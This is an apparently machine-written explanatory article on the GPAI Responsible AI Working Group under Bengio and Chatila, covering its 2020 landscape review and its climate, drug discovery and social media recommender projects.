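# The GPAI Responsible AI Working Group under Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila

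## How the working group began and what it reported in 2020

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is an international body in which governments and independent experts work together on the development and use of artificial intelligence. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020 and divided its work among four expert groups, including the Working Group on the Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI, or Responsible AI Working Group. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Raja Chatila, a French roboticist, co-chaired the group and signed its reports to GPAI's summits of December 2020 and November 2021. By "responsible AI" the group meant AI that is human-centred, fair, respectful of human rights and useful to the public good. It had no power to make rules and worked through studies, recommendations and practical projects, mainly on climate change,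 drug discovery and social media. Bengio later became a leading voice on frontier AI safety, the effort to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models.

### Origin and structure of GPAI

The idea came from Canada and France, whose ministers called for an international study group on AI in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Government experts would work with specialists from science, industry and civil society to analyse the evidence on AI and its consequences. According to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, the model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. In December 2018 the Prime Minister of Canada published a proposed mandate for an "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence", which would write reports and assessments at its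 members' request.

Eighteen months later the plan had a new name and a more practical focus. In the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the members committed to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied activities. They also wanted the experts to investigate immediately how AI could be used against COVID-19. GPAI would still assess the evidence, but the emphasis on projects helps explain why the working group spent its first months looking for practical work to do rather than surveying the science of AI.

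The United States joined late because its government had feared that the new body would hamper AI development with rigid standards. It dropped its opposition only in May 2020. By then, Science|Business reported, it was more worried about China's influence over the technology.

GPAI's Council, made up of ministers or deputy ministers of the member governments, has the final say. Below it, according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), a Steering Committee of five government and six non-government representatives draws up work plans, and a plenary brings together the 100 to 150 experts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation that had issued its own AI principles in 2019, hosts the Secretariat in Paris. Two centres of expertise gave the experts staff and project support. The one in Paris, at the French computer science institute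 Inria, supported the groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. The Montréal Centre of Expertise (CEIMIA) supported the groups on data governance and responsible AI. Canada committed up to C$15 million over five years. GPAI has since grown to more than 500 experts and added a third centre, in Tokyo, according to the OECD's page *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

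### The co-chairs and their group

Canada and France invited Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila to co-chair the working group. Both accepted "without hesitation", they wrote in a September 2020 blog post, *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI*. Bengio had founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and taught at the Université de Montréal. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his research on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Chatila was a professor at Sorbonne University, where he directed the Institute of Intelligent Systems and Robotics and a laboratory on human-machine interaction. The press took more notice of Bengio at the launch. Science|Business called him the "star recruit" and reported hopes that his name would give GPAI immediate credibility.

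The group's mandate was to foster the responsible development, use and governance of human-centred AI "in congruence with the UN Sustainable Development Goals". These goals (SDGs) are 17 aims that UN members adopted in 2015, including good health, quality education and climate action. The group went on to use the SDGs to choose its subjects.

GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), the co-chairs' report to the Montréal Summit, puts the group at 30 members and seven observers. The earlier blog post gives a total of 32 experts but lists 30 members and three observers at the end. Fourteen members came from technical fields and 16 from the social sciences and humanities, and 40% were women. Academics made up 63% of the members, and the rest came from companies (17%), non-profits (13%) and the public sector (7%). The members included Jack Clark of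 OpenAI, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his work on the control of advanced AI, was an observer. The members lived in 17 countries, none of them in Africa, and the co-chairs acknowledged that the group needed more people from the Global South.

Founding governments designated some members, and UNESCO recommended the others. They all acted as individuals. According to a notice at the front of the report, its contents are the experts' personal opinions and do not necessarily reflect the views of their employers, GPAI, the OECD or the member states. The group's recommendations therefore did not bind any government. By 2021, GPAI expected its experts to volunteer about six to eight hours a month.

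The pandemic added a second body. In July 2020, at the invitation of GPAI's task force, the working group formed a subgroup on AI and pandemic response under Alice Oh, a Korean computer scientist and member of the group, and Paul Suetens, an emeritus professor at KU Leuven in Belgium. In GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020), they described a body of 21 members, most of whom applied AI to medical problems. Its first study, a review of AI tools for COVID-19, found three main obstacles: data protection rules that differed between countries, a shortage of reliable data, and public distrust. The makers of a Mexican tool for diagnosing COVID-19 from medical images, for example, could not convince local hospitals that it would save clinicians work. Thirteen members rated the study's recommendations, and the subgroup then settled on three priorities:

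- a global framework for the governance of health data;
- public education about applications such as contact tracing;
- direct support for projects that might bring quick relief.

### The landscape review

The working group first met on 31 July 2020. At its second meeting, on 25 August, it decided to start by surveying existing efforts to promote responsible AI, to find gaps and avoid repeating other people's work. A public tender in September drew nine proposals. Nine volunteers from the group, Chatila among them, judged the bids in two rounds and on 28 September chose The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. The deadline was the December summit, which left eight weeks. The Future Society worked independently but consulted the group throughout, and it submitted the landscape review on 23 November.

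The review starts from a catalogue of 214 initiatives. The Future Society defined an initiative broadly, as any deliberate attempt to create formal or informal mechanisms that affect how people behave, so the catalogue includes laws, guidelines, research agendas, conferences and software tools. The team began with three published inventories of AI principles, added material from the working group and from its own earlier mapping, searched for initiatives from countries that had few entries, and asked the group's members for more. It sorted the results into three overlapping categories: 120 on ethics, such as codes of conduct; 117 on governance, such as standards and audits; and 52 on "social good", meaning applied projects that serve the SDGs.

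The average starting date was April 2018 for ethics, November 2018 for governance and February 2019 for social good. The Future Society took this as a sign that the field was moving from principles to practice to applied projects, but the evidence for that trend is weak because the averages are only ten months apart and the catalogue was not a random sample.

The regional imbalance was much larger. Over 58% of the initiatives came from Europe and North America, while three, or 1.4%, came from Africa. Emerging and developing economies other than China supplied 19, of which 14 were social good projects and five dealt with ethics or governance. On these figures, poorer countries were applying AI to local problems while richer ones wrote most of the rules and principles. The Future Society warned that this could hinder adoption of responsible AI in the countries with so few initiatives.

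Some of the gap comes from how the team searched. The Future Society stated that the catalogue was not comprehensive, and that the backgrounds of its staff and of the working group's members had probably influenced which regions were missing. It also reported that the team worked in six European languages, Chinese and Japanese, and that significant gaps remained for African, Arabic, Central and Eastern European and South-East Asian initiatives. The timetable allowed only a few days to update the catalogue before scoring began. The 1.4% therefore reflects only what this team could find in a short time, and the true share for Africa may well have been higher.

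To pick out promising initiatives, The Future Society scored them in stages, using 23 indicators under four criteria.

| Stage | Criteria (0 to 5 points each) | Rule | Initiatives left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | None | None | 214 |
| Preliminary evaluation | Potential to contribute to GPAI's objectives; diversity and inclusiveness | At least 7 points out of 10 | 64 |
| Granular evaluation | The same two, plus effectiveness and alignment with the SDGs and the OECD's AI principles; maturity and potential for adoption | More than 15 points out of 20 | 35 |
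| Removal of near-duplicates | Similarity in country, sector, category and organisation | Keep the higher scorer | 30 |

(A footnote in the review puts the number at the scoring stage at 207, the size of the catalogue on 22 October; it reached 214 by 11 November.)

Effectiveness was scored only in the second round, after about 150 initiatives had been eliminated. An initiative with three points for its fit with GPAI and three for inclusiveness was eliminated however good its results. Even in the second round, most indicators covered inputs and activities, such as budget, team and target audience, because most of the initiatives were too young to have outcomes. The Future Society also reported a correlation of 0.36 between the preliminary and the granular scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, and took it as some confirmation of the preliminary ones. This is weak support, and the second score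 included both criteria of the first, which alone would produce some correlation. However, the absence of low scorers from the second round would also have lowered the figure.

The final 30 ranged from the OECD's AI principles and the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from a 2017 conference in California, to iGamma, a Mexican system that assesses the condition of ecosystems. The two from Africa were Open Kinyarwanda, a public voice dataset for Rwanda's main language, and a healthcare initiative run by Insilico Medicine, a company based in Hong Kong. The list also included AIMS, a tool for checking company statements on modern slavery; The Future Society was itself one of the organisations behind it. Another entry, a British review of online targeting, came from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, with which working group member Roger Taylor was affiliated. Representatives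 of 25 of the 30 answered a questionnaire, so much of the information on successes and difficulties came from the initiatives themselves. The shortlist is useful as a source of examples but much less reliable as a ranking.

### From nine recommendations to five committees

The Future Society derived four areas for action and nine recommendations from this material. The last column of the table shows which areas the co-chairs then singled out in their own report.

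| Area for action | Recommendations | "Especially pertinent" to the co-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct resources to the most pressing global issues | 1. Choose issues by a systematic process<br>2. Create a committee for each chosen issue | Yes |
| Design initiatives for impact | 3. Agree on a common taxonomy and an international measurement system<br>4. Develop a method of impact assessment | No |
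| Strengthen the ecosystem | 5. Create a committee on governance<br>6. Improve coordination among initiatives<br>7. Help policymakers build capacity | Yes |
| Champion diversity and inclusion | 8. Develop and spread good practices<br>9. Form partnerships to collect representative input | Yes |

The Future Society argued that the working group should set priorities because most initiatives tried to do too much. It wanted the group to pick issues with the help of the SDGs and test each against four factors: impact (is there a strong global need?), urgency (is there an opening for progress now?), feasibility (can AI help safely and at reasonable cost?) and relevance (is GPAI the right body?). The group would repeat the exercise periodically, perhaps every year, and watch for early warnings of new problems. The review adds that some issues are not for AI to solve.

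Another complaint was that many initiatives could not explain how their activities would lead to results and had no clear way to measure their impact. The Future Society proposed that GPAI's governments agree on metrics at three levels. The first covered the AI system before release, including its fairness, its energy use and whether it behaved as expected. The second covered the system in use, including how many people its decisions affected, how far humans intervened and how serious the consequences of a failure would be. The third covered the system's effect on society, which the 231 official SDG indicators could measure. Governments would apply the metrics through an impact assessment method that included audits. Benchmarks and audits later became central to frontier AI safety too, where they address different harms.

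The governance committee was to study how to hold people accountable for what AI systems do. Developers and operators would have to keep their systems traceable, so that investigators could tell an unlucky failure from negligence or malice and find the person responsible. Where AI supports high-stakes decisions, The Future Society argued for judging the final decision as well as the tool's accuracy, since a person can decide badly even with an accurate tool. It also suggested a formal inclusion strategy for GPAI, material in more languages, and work with the OECD, UNESCO and the World Health Organization to bring in marginalised groups and the Global South.

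The co-chairs presented their report at GPAI's first summit, the Montréal Summit, held online in early December 2020. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, opened the summit by warning that AI could "create new challenges if left unchecked", as Darpan Magazine's *PM warns of dangers of unchecked AI* (2020) reported. In their report, Bengio and Chatila left the impact area off their list of pertinent areas and gave no reason. They kept part of it by suggesting that the governance committee work on certification, assessment and audits, with safety among the metrics, but they dropped the agreed taxonomy and the common measurement system. The new committees would therefore start without a shared way to measure impact, which The Future Society had found missing in many other initiatives.

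The catalogue seems to have had little influence on the choice of subjects. The co-chairs raised the idea of committees on 5 October, at the same meeting where The Future Society presented its work plan. On 8 November, two weeks before the review was complete, they asked members which of five committees they would like to join. In the review, The Future Society attributes the four thematic priorities to the working group itself. It considered them relevant under its four factors but published no scores for them, just as it had published none for climate or any rival subject. The co-chairs said they wanted areas where markets and current government policies fall short of the SDGs or other key objectives, and where members were willing to do the work.

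They announced five committees, three of which (climate change, drug discovery and social media) led to projects in 2021:

- Drug Discovery and Open Science (SDG 3, good health and well-being) would look for ways to direct AI-assisted research towards public health needs such as antibiotic resistance, and for licensing terms that favour poor countries.
- Climate Change (SDG 13, climate action) would promote the use of AI against climate change, for instance to make renewable energy more productive, and try to reduce the environmental cost of AI itself.
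- AI and Education (SDG 4, quality education) would define joint projects to support teachers, improve learning and its assessment, and monitor what AI does to education.
- Governance and Transparency of Social Media (SDG 16, peace, justice and strong institutions) would draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable manipulation in advertising and social media, and encourage research on tools to detect fake news.
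- Issues about and Means of Governance would serve the other four, since each of them would need rules on matters such as data sharing and licensing.

Two of these remits were narrower than in the landscape review. The Future Society had combined biodiversity with climate change, and it had asked the social media committee to enable independent research on recommender systems, the software that learns from users' behaviour what to show each of them. The co-chairs' description doesn't mention biodiversity or this research. The co-chairs did allow for more committees from mid-2021, on goals such as peace or hunger.

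## The 2021 report and the climate and drug discovery projects

### How the group chose its projects

The working group's priority projects for 2021 were climate change and social media, and it pursued drug discovery jointly with the pandemic subgroup. Education and general governance did not become priority projects. In GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021), written for the Paris Summit, Bengio and Chatila attributed the choice to "a process of ideation and engagement" with GPAI's Steering Committee and Council. They did not describe what either body had asked for or why the other committees' projects were not chosen, so it is unclear how far governments shaped the list. They justified the climate project by noting that every member country had put the subject at the top of its agenda.

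The Steering Committee agreed that both projects should continue in 2022. The co-chairs conceded that "prioritisation is hard" and promised a broader vision for the following year, but the next report, GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022), followed the governments' preferences more openly. In it, Chatila and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal who had succeeded Bengio as co-chair, put the Council's three top priorities at the centre of the group's work: climate and biodiversity, health, and human rights. Education was not among them. The group had grown from 35 experts to 64, partly because it absorbed the pandemic subgroup early in 2022.

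### The climate report

Chatila co-led the climate project with Nicolas Miailhe, the founder of The Future Society. Outside specialists from two non-profits, the Centre for AI & Climate and Climate Change AI, wrote the report, *Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues, 2021). They tested their main points with 50 experts at a workshop and revised the draft under a steering group that included Chatila and two other working group members.

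They presented the result on 8 November 2021 at COP26, the UN climate conference. According to *A responsible AI strategy for climate action* (2021), this was a preliminary version, which the working group would adopt at the Paris Summit on 11 and 12 November.

Chatila and Miailhe make the economic argument in the foreword. Companies that emit greenhouse gases do not pay for the harm they cause, so they have too little reason to buy tools that would cut their emissions. AI developers can usually earn more elsewhere, so too few of them work on climate problems. Chatila and Miailhe conclude that governments should directly support research, innovation and deployment. Clutton-Brock and colleagues list inadequate carbon pricing among the obstacles. A proper carbon price would make companies pay for the harm, but other obstacles on the list would remain. Companies would still keep useful data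 to themselves, for example, and there would still be little money in climate science or in helping people adapt to a warmer climate.

The 48 recommendations, which Climate Change AI's *Climate Change and AI* (2021) announced on the day of the COP26 presentation, fall into eight areas.

| Area | Recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and digital infrastructure | 6 | Set up data task forces for energy, transport and other sectors |
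| Research and innovation funding | 8 | Choose projects for their effect on the climate, not for their technology |
| Deployment | 5 | Put AI experts on government climate policy teams |
| AI's negative impacts | 4 | Give no public money to AI that runs counter to climate goals |
| Responsible implementation | 3 | Pay civil society participants for their time |
| Assessment of AI's overall impact | 5 | Require reports on life-cycle emissions, where appropriate |
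| Capacity building | 8 | Train policymakers and industry leaders in AI |
| International collaboration | 9 | Pool research funds |

Only nine of the 48 recommendations, those on negative impacts and on assessment, deal mainly with AI's own emissions. Most of the others would help people use AI for climate purposes. Chatila and Miailhe added that the report was not a delivery plan and that someone still had to work out how to carry out the recommendations.

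### How AI raises emissions

Clutton-Brock and colleagues distinguished three ways in which AI can increase emissions:

- **Harmful applications.** Oil and gas companies use AI to find and extract more fuel. The authors cited a market research firm's 2018 forecast that AI and other advanced analytics would add $425 billion to the industry's profits by 2025. They also thought it plausible that personalised advertising increases consumption.
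- **System-wide effects.** Self-driving technology can make each journey more efficient, but it also makes driving easier. If people then travel more by car, total emissions may rise.
- **Computing.** Training and running AI models takes electricity, and manufacturing the hardware causes emissions as well. The amount depends on the method, the equipment and the source of the power.

The authors suspected that applications do much more damage than computing. They argued that computing gets more attention because it is easier to measure, and because some companies may prefer to discuss how efficient their algorithms are rather than how customers use them. They had no totals to support this and acknowledged that reliable figures for the effects of applications were scarce. They also wrote before the boom in generative AI, so the balance may have shifted since.

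Even the figures for computing were poor. Researchers could estimate the energy used in one training run, but they did not know how often companies retrained or ran their models, and data centre operators did not publish the share of their load that went to AI. The report called for operators to disclose that share, divided into development, training and everyday use, and for organisations that use AI to report how much computing they needed, and when and where it took place. It did not recommend imposing this on everyone, since for many systems the cost of an assessment might exceed its benefit, and it left governments to decide who would have to report.

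### A case study: the British electricity grid

The report's case study on electricity forecasting in Britain has some of the clearest numbers of the 13. A grid operator must match supply and demand at every moment, but power stations can take minutes or hours to respond to an instruction, so the operator has to act on a forecast. Demand varies with the weather, the economy, holidays and big sporting events, and the growth of wind and solar power makes supply harder to predict too.

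National Grid's system operator and Open Climate Fix used deep learning to forecast demand. They tried more than 500 variants of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots. The best one had an average error of 200 megawatts for forecasts half an hour ahead, a third of the old system's error, and 450 megawatts for forecasts two days ahead, half the old error. The operator's control room then adopted the method. Clutton-Brock and colleagues didn't estimate the emissions this saved. They also favoured mature technologies when choosing their 13 cases, so readers can't infer from them how often such projects fail.

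Several things discouraged other operators from doing the same. Good data on weather and national demand were hard to get, and a model trained on one country's habits might not work in another. Operators were wary of sharing their models and code, so they duplicated each other's work. Many networks also had no financial incentive to forecast better, and regulators did not always realise that better forecasts could reduce bills.

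To solve the data problem, the report proposed a task force that would find out what data the energy sector needs and what already exists, and under which licences, then recommend rules to make companies share more. Data would be open unless it raised privacy, security, commercial or governance concerns that could not be resolved, and government portals would make it easy to find. The report also suggested a publicly funded research challenge on forecasting supply and demand.

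The idea for the task force came from Britain, which had set one up for energy data by 2019, so this part of the advice was mainly for other countries. A task force would do little about incentives, however, because a network operator that gains nothing from a better forecast has little reason to use better data. For incentives, the advice included only more general ideas, such as putting AI experts on policy teams and joint public and private investment in start-ups that serve regulated industries.

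### What followed the climate report

For 2022, Bengio and Chatila planned an index to compare countries' performance on climate and AI, a growing online collection of examples, and a more detailed roadmap. The three outputs that Régis and Chatila described a year later were different:

- a report with the OECD on how to measure AI's environmental footprint;
- a guide with which electricity companies could assess whether they were ready to use AI, the first of four such booklets;
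- a draft report on biodiversity, the subject that the climate report had left for later.

The footprint report is the closest of the three to the earlier recommendations on emissions. It separates the direct effects of computing, which are mostly negative, from the indirect effects of applications, which can go either way. It identifies five gaps: a lack of measurement standards, too little data, difficulty separating AI from other computing, neglect of effects other than energy use and emissions, and poor transparency and equity. So a year after the climate report, governments that wanted to make reporting compulsory still had no agreed way to measure what companies should report. In 2024, *AI for Good*, from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, still found only "limited regulations" that pushed AI development towards environmental aims.

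The results described here are publications, not policies adopted by governments. Régis and Chatila wrote that several member countries had shown "high interest" in supporting further work, but they did not name a law, budget or purchasing rule that resulted from the advice. The project continued with GPAI's *Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment Workshop Report* (2023). In *Artificial Intelligence for the Environment*, CEIMIA, the Montréal Centre of Expertise, invites member governments to help put the biodiversity recommendations into practice. CEIMIA's *Climate change and artificial intelligence* lists the original project, which was only meant to provide recommendations, as completed.

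A government policy that resembles one of the 48 recommendations would be weak evidence of influence too, because the report often recommended what some government was already doing. For instance, Britain already required net zero commitments from its suppliers, and in June 2021 Germany had announced a programme worth about $170 million for environmentally and socially just AI. Showing influence would require evidence that a government changed its plans after reading the report.

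### Drug discovery and the market for antibiotics

Bengio led GPAI's project "AI for public-domain drug discovery" with Alice Oh, co-chair of the pandemic subgroup. The project's report, *Artificial Intelligence for Public Good Drug Discovery* (Cohen and Layne, 2021), drew on more than 25 experts, who met about once a month from May to September 2021. Allison Cohen worked at Mila, Bengio's institute, and Elliot Layne was a doctoral student at McGill University.

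The argument again starts from a market failure. Bringing a drug through trials and regulatory review costs between $1 billion and $3 billion and can take ten years or more. A company has to recover that money, along with the cost of its failed candidates, from sales. But doctors reserve new antibiotics for patients whose infections resist the older ones, because wider use would breed resistance to the new drugs too. This limits sales most for the antibiotics that are most valuable as a reserve, so most pharmaceutical companies had more or less stopped looking for new antibiotics.

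Cohen and Layne compare this with a British review's projection that drug-resistant infections could kill 10 million people a year by 2050. GARDP (2026), a non-profit that develops antibiotics, cites a newer, slightly lower estimate of more than 8 million associated deaths a year by 2050, compared with about 4.7 million in 2021. Resistant infections directly caused 1.1 million of the 2021 deaths. GARDP also reports that market problems still limit investment.

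AI could make the search for new drugs cheaper. Researchers had already used it to find halicin, an antibiotic that works against a group of bacteria for which very few new drugs had appeared in 50 years. But the models need large amounts of data, including data on compounds that failed, and companies seldom release such data. Patents protect a finished drug but not the experiments behind it, so companies can often protect their experimental results only by keeping them secret. Bengio called the lack of open data "a failure of the principle of profit maximization by individual actors" in Science|Business' *AI-assisted drug discovery held back by private sector secrecy on datasets* (2021).

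Cohen and Layne acknowledged that better algorithms would not fix the market by themselves. Better algorithms would also not remove the slowest steps. For COVID-19, it took a couple of months to find the first drug candidate and eight more to complete the trials. Cohen and Layne therefore wanted public money at every stage. Grants would pay for academic research and open datasets. Procurement contracts would then cover part of a company's development costs and reward good results, with several companies trying different approaches at once. In return, governments could demand that the companies share their data and sell the drugs cheaply in poorer countries.

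The difficulty was how to pay companies for data that competitors could use. Cohen and Layne considered three options: a new legal right to royalties, public recognition like the credit academics get from citations, and government payments once a dataset had proved its worth. Recognition alone would probably make the contracts more expensive, since companies would want compensation for the earnings they gave up. The other two require someone to decide how much one dataset contributed to a drug, which may be very hard when a model has learned from many. Cohen and Layne also warned that spreading information about dangerous viruses becomes riskier as custom molecules become easier to make, which limits how open the data can safely be.

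### From seven recommendations to six

Cohen and Layne made seven recommendations in 2021. Régis and Chatila listed six of them in 2022:

1. Fund academic research that combines AI with drug discovery, especially where companies invest too little.
2. Build up AI skills and tools among the people who develop drugs.
3. Use procurement to turn academic prototypes into finished drugs and industrial methods.
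4. Pay for clinical trials of promising drugs when the market will not.
5. Coordinate these policies internationally and secure low prices for poorer countries.
6. Create an international non-profit organisation, or use an existing one, to manage the joint projects.

The missing item was a deeper study of which incentives and contracts would persuade companies to share data. It may have been dropped because it proposed more research rather than a policy, but it concerned the least settled part of the plan.

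GARDP was already a strong candidate for the last recommendation. Cohen and Layne had compared two existing organisations on six criteria, including international membership, low prices and open data. GARDP met all six. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which had helped create GARDP, met all but open data.

By October 2022 the project had moved from advice to advocacy. In *AI for Public Good Drug Discovery*, Cohen and Layne (2022) reported on conversations with public bodies, companies, investors and international health organisations. They heard that antibiotic resistance was among the G7 countries' top three priorities and that the finance ministers had committed to supporting drug research. They also heard that venture capital firms were unsuitable investors because they wanted their money back too soon. Some feedback complicated the case for open data. Companies found many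 public datasets out of date, poor or unsuitable, so they had to produce their own. Health organisations added that countries in the Global South often supplied data without sharing in the benefits.

Cohen and Layne then proposed a "moonshot", an international initiative to connect organisations such as GARDP with AI specialists. They planned to seek support in Canada first and use it to win over the rest of the G7. A pilot with a health organisation would follow. They were also studying whether Canada could copy BARDA, a US government programme that had helped fund Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine.

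These were still plans. Cohen and Layne named no government that had changed its grants or contracts in response to the 2021 report, and they did not present the G7 commitment as a result of their work. Industry had also begun to act earlier. Science|Business noted that 23 pharmaceutical companies had set up a $1 billion fund for antibiotics in July 2020. CEIMIA's undated project page, *Artificial intelligence for drug discovery*, still describes the international partnership as a goal, and the centre is looking for organisations to join.

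## The social media study and what came of it

### The feedback loop

For its social media project, one of its priorities for 2021, the working group asked whether recommender systems lead people towards harmful content. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah et al., 2021) argued that nobody outside the companies could answer this reliably, and proposed a way for governments to find out. Alistair Knott was a computer scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand. Raja Chatila and Stuart Russell helped design the work.

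A typical recommender first shortlists items that similar users have liked. It then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, for instance by clicking, sharing or commenting, and puts the most likely ones at the top of the feed. The company regularly retrains the system on what users did.

Retraining creates a feedback loop. Users mostly choose from what the feed shows them, so their clicks partly reflect the system's earlier recommendations. Companies try to weaken the loop by mixing in items for which the system has no strong prediction, but some of the feed always depends on past behaviour.

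Knott and colleagues used a 2019 model by Jiang and colleagues at Google DeepMind to show where this could lead. In the model, μₜ is a user's interest in every available item at time t. Interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the user ignores it. A "filter bubble" forms if the distance between the user's current and original interests, ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, can grow without limit. This drift is fastest when the recommender has perfect information about the user's tastes and shows only the favourites. In simulations, the drift was slower with recommenders that were less accurate or explored more.

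The model assumes that a click always increases interest, but people also get bored. Knott and colleagues treated the model as a reason to investigate, and added evidence that users are slightly biased towards moral outrage, falsehoods and posts about political opponents. A recommender that learns such a bias could strengthen it a little with every round. Müller and Schwarz also found that hate crimes against refugees in Germany fell during nationwide Facebook outages, which is some evidence of offline harm from Facebook as a whole, though not from its recommender in particular.

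### Why outside studies could not settle the question

Researchers without access to a platform had tried five main methods, and their results pointed in different directions.

| Method | Example of a result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare populations | Polarisation in the US grew fastest among older people, who used social media least | Other differences between the groups may explain the result |
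| Log volunteers' browsing | Few views of far-right videos on YouTube came from its recommendations | Volunteers may be unusual, and the logs did not show what YouTube recommended |
| Query a platform's public data | YouTube tended to steer viewers away from extreme channels | The data described an anonymous user with no viewing history |
| Run automated accounts | YouTube offered more far-right content to an account that had engaged with it; Reddit and Gab did not | Simple programs do not behave like people |
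| Ask people to change their habits | Americans who gave up Facebook for four weeks were less polarised; people in Bosnia and Herzegovina who gave it up had a lower regard for other ethnic groups | The experiment changes how people use the platform, not how the recommender works |

Some of the disagreement may be real, since effects probably differ between platforms, countries and years. The more basic problem is that none of the five methods can show whether a recommender causes a change in behaviour. To learn that, someone has to alter the recommender and leave everything else alone, which outsiders cannot do.

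*Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) describes one outside team that came close. Wolfowicz and colleagues recruited young adults in East Jerusalem who were new to Twitter. They asked half of them to open an account without giving Twitter their existing contacts, so that its recommender had less information about them. After four months the groups did not differ overall in radicalisation, but the sample was small and the researchers could not be sure that everyone had followed the instructions.

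### What a company could measure

Social media companies already run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to groups, give each group a different version of the recommender and compare what the users do. The usual aim is to keep people on the platform. Knott and colleagues wanted governments to persuade companies to also record how users responded to harmful content during these tests. Users would not notice the extra measurement.

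An invented example shows what such a test can establish. A company randomly divides 200,000 users into two groups of 100,000, each with a different recommender. In the first group 400 people click on extremist material, and in the second 520 do. The shares are 0.40% and 0.52%, a difference of 0.12 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how much this difference would vary by chance if the company repeated the test, is

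√(0.0040 × 0.9960 ÷ 100,000 + 0.0052 × 0.9948 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 percentage points. The difference is four times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.18 points. Since only chance decided who got which recommender, the company can conclude that the second version caused more people to click, by roughly 30%.

The test does not show that anyone became more extreme. Some of the additional 120 people may have been curious or appalled. It also does not show that the first version is safe, because both groups had a recommender. The result might differ in another country or over several years.

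The example also shows why the groups have to be large. With 10,000 users per group and the same rates, 40 people would click in one group and 52 in the other, a difference the company could not distinguish from chance. Few people look at terrorist material, and platforms delete it when they find it. Knott and colleagues therefore suggested counting searches for it, or checking old logs to see who had viewed items that the platform identified only later. They also considered measuring engagement with milder content, such as borderline hate speech. Many more people see such content, which makes differences easier to detect, but most of them will never become violent extremists, so the differences are weaker evidence about violent extremism.

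After Knott and colleagues finished their 2021 report, Twitter showed that a company could publish an experiment of this kind. When it introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it kept a control group on a feed in reverse chronological order. Huszár and colleagues later compared more than 11 million of these users with 46 million who had the recommender. The recommender amplified politicians' tweets in every country they examined, often to more than twice the level in the control group. But it generally amplified far-left and far-right politicians less than moderate ones, which counts against the simple claim that algorithms favour extremes. Knott and colleagues replied that an average over millions of users could hide a strong effect on a small minority. The Twitter study did not measure terrorist content, so it left their question open.

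### New Zealand and the definition of harm

New Zealand was the test case. In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and livestreamed the attack. Two months later Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies promised to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. The companies also promised to review whether their algorithms drove users towards it.

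Knott and colleagues chose this category mainly because companies and governments were already working on it together. Companies shared a database of digital fingerprints of terrorist videos and images through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), and used it to remove copies. But GIFCT had no official definition of the category, and its members' definitions differed. The database had originally focused on Islamist groups, and GIFCT did not propose to cover white supremacists, the movement behind the Christchurch attack, more systematically until 2021.

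The project's other strand was based on the premise that definitions of harmful content should vary between countries and that the communities most often targeted by abuse should have the most influence over them. In June 2021 the researchers held a meeting with Māori, Pasifika, religious, ethnic, refugee and migrant communities, and paid for participants' travel and accommodation. Many participants said that officials and companies had consulted them repeatedly over the previous three or four years, without pay, and had started over each time. The researchers responded by collecting the communities' earlier submissions before asking for more.

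The two strands remained separate in 2021. The proposed experiment used the companies' category, and the consultation had not yet produced definitions that a company could test. A 2023 report from the project, on crowdsourcing the examples used to train harmful-content classifiers, again addressed who should define harm.

### Privacy, consent and trade secrets

Under the proposal, an outside researcher would sign a non-disclosure agreement and join the company's engineers to check that they ran the study as described. The company and the researchers would agree on the method in advance and publish the results as a scientific paper. The paper would report only averages over large groups and would not reveal how the recommender worked.

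Companies and civil society groups discussed the plan at GIFCT in 2022. They saw little danger in the published results and worried more about what the embedded researcher would see. They also disagreed about consent. Users accept experiments when they agree to a platform's terms of service, but it was unclear whether this covered research on extremism conducted for outsiders. Twitter's lawyers had decided that Huszár and colleagues needed no further consent because the company had set up the experiment to improve its product. Their reasoning may satisfy the terms of service, but it does not answer the ethical question, since most users do not know they are taking part.

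Another risk was that a government could use such a study for its own political ends, so Knott and colleagues wanted rules limiting the study's purpose to citizens' wellbeing. They also suggested using individual records to model how people become radicalised, to check whether milder content was a useful warning sign. They acknowledged that the same models could be used for surveillance.

### The 2022 pilot and its outcome

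The New Zealand government put the researchers in touch with Twitter, which informally offered to run their study using Huszár and colleagues' method. Twitter wanted to combine it with new software from OpenMined, a non-profit whose tools let researchers analyse data without seeing it. These talks stalled, but in September 2022 Ardern announced a broader scheme, the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, with New Zealand, the United States, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined. The Spinoff's *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement* reported a commitment of $1.5 million. Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's head of legal and policy, told RNZ (2022) that the initiative could provide "a far more robust evidence base" for policy.

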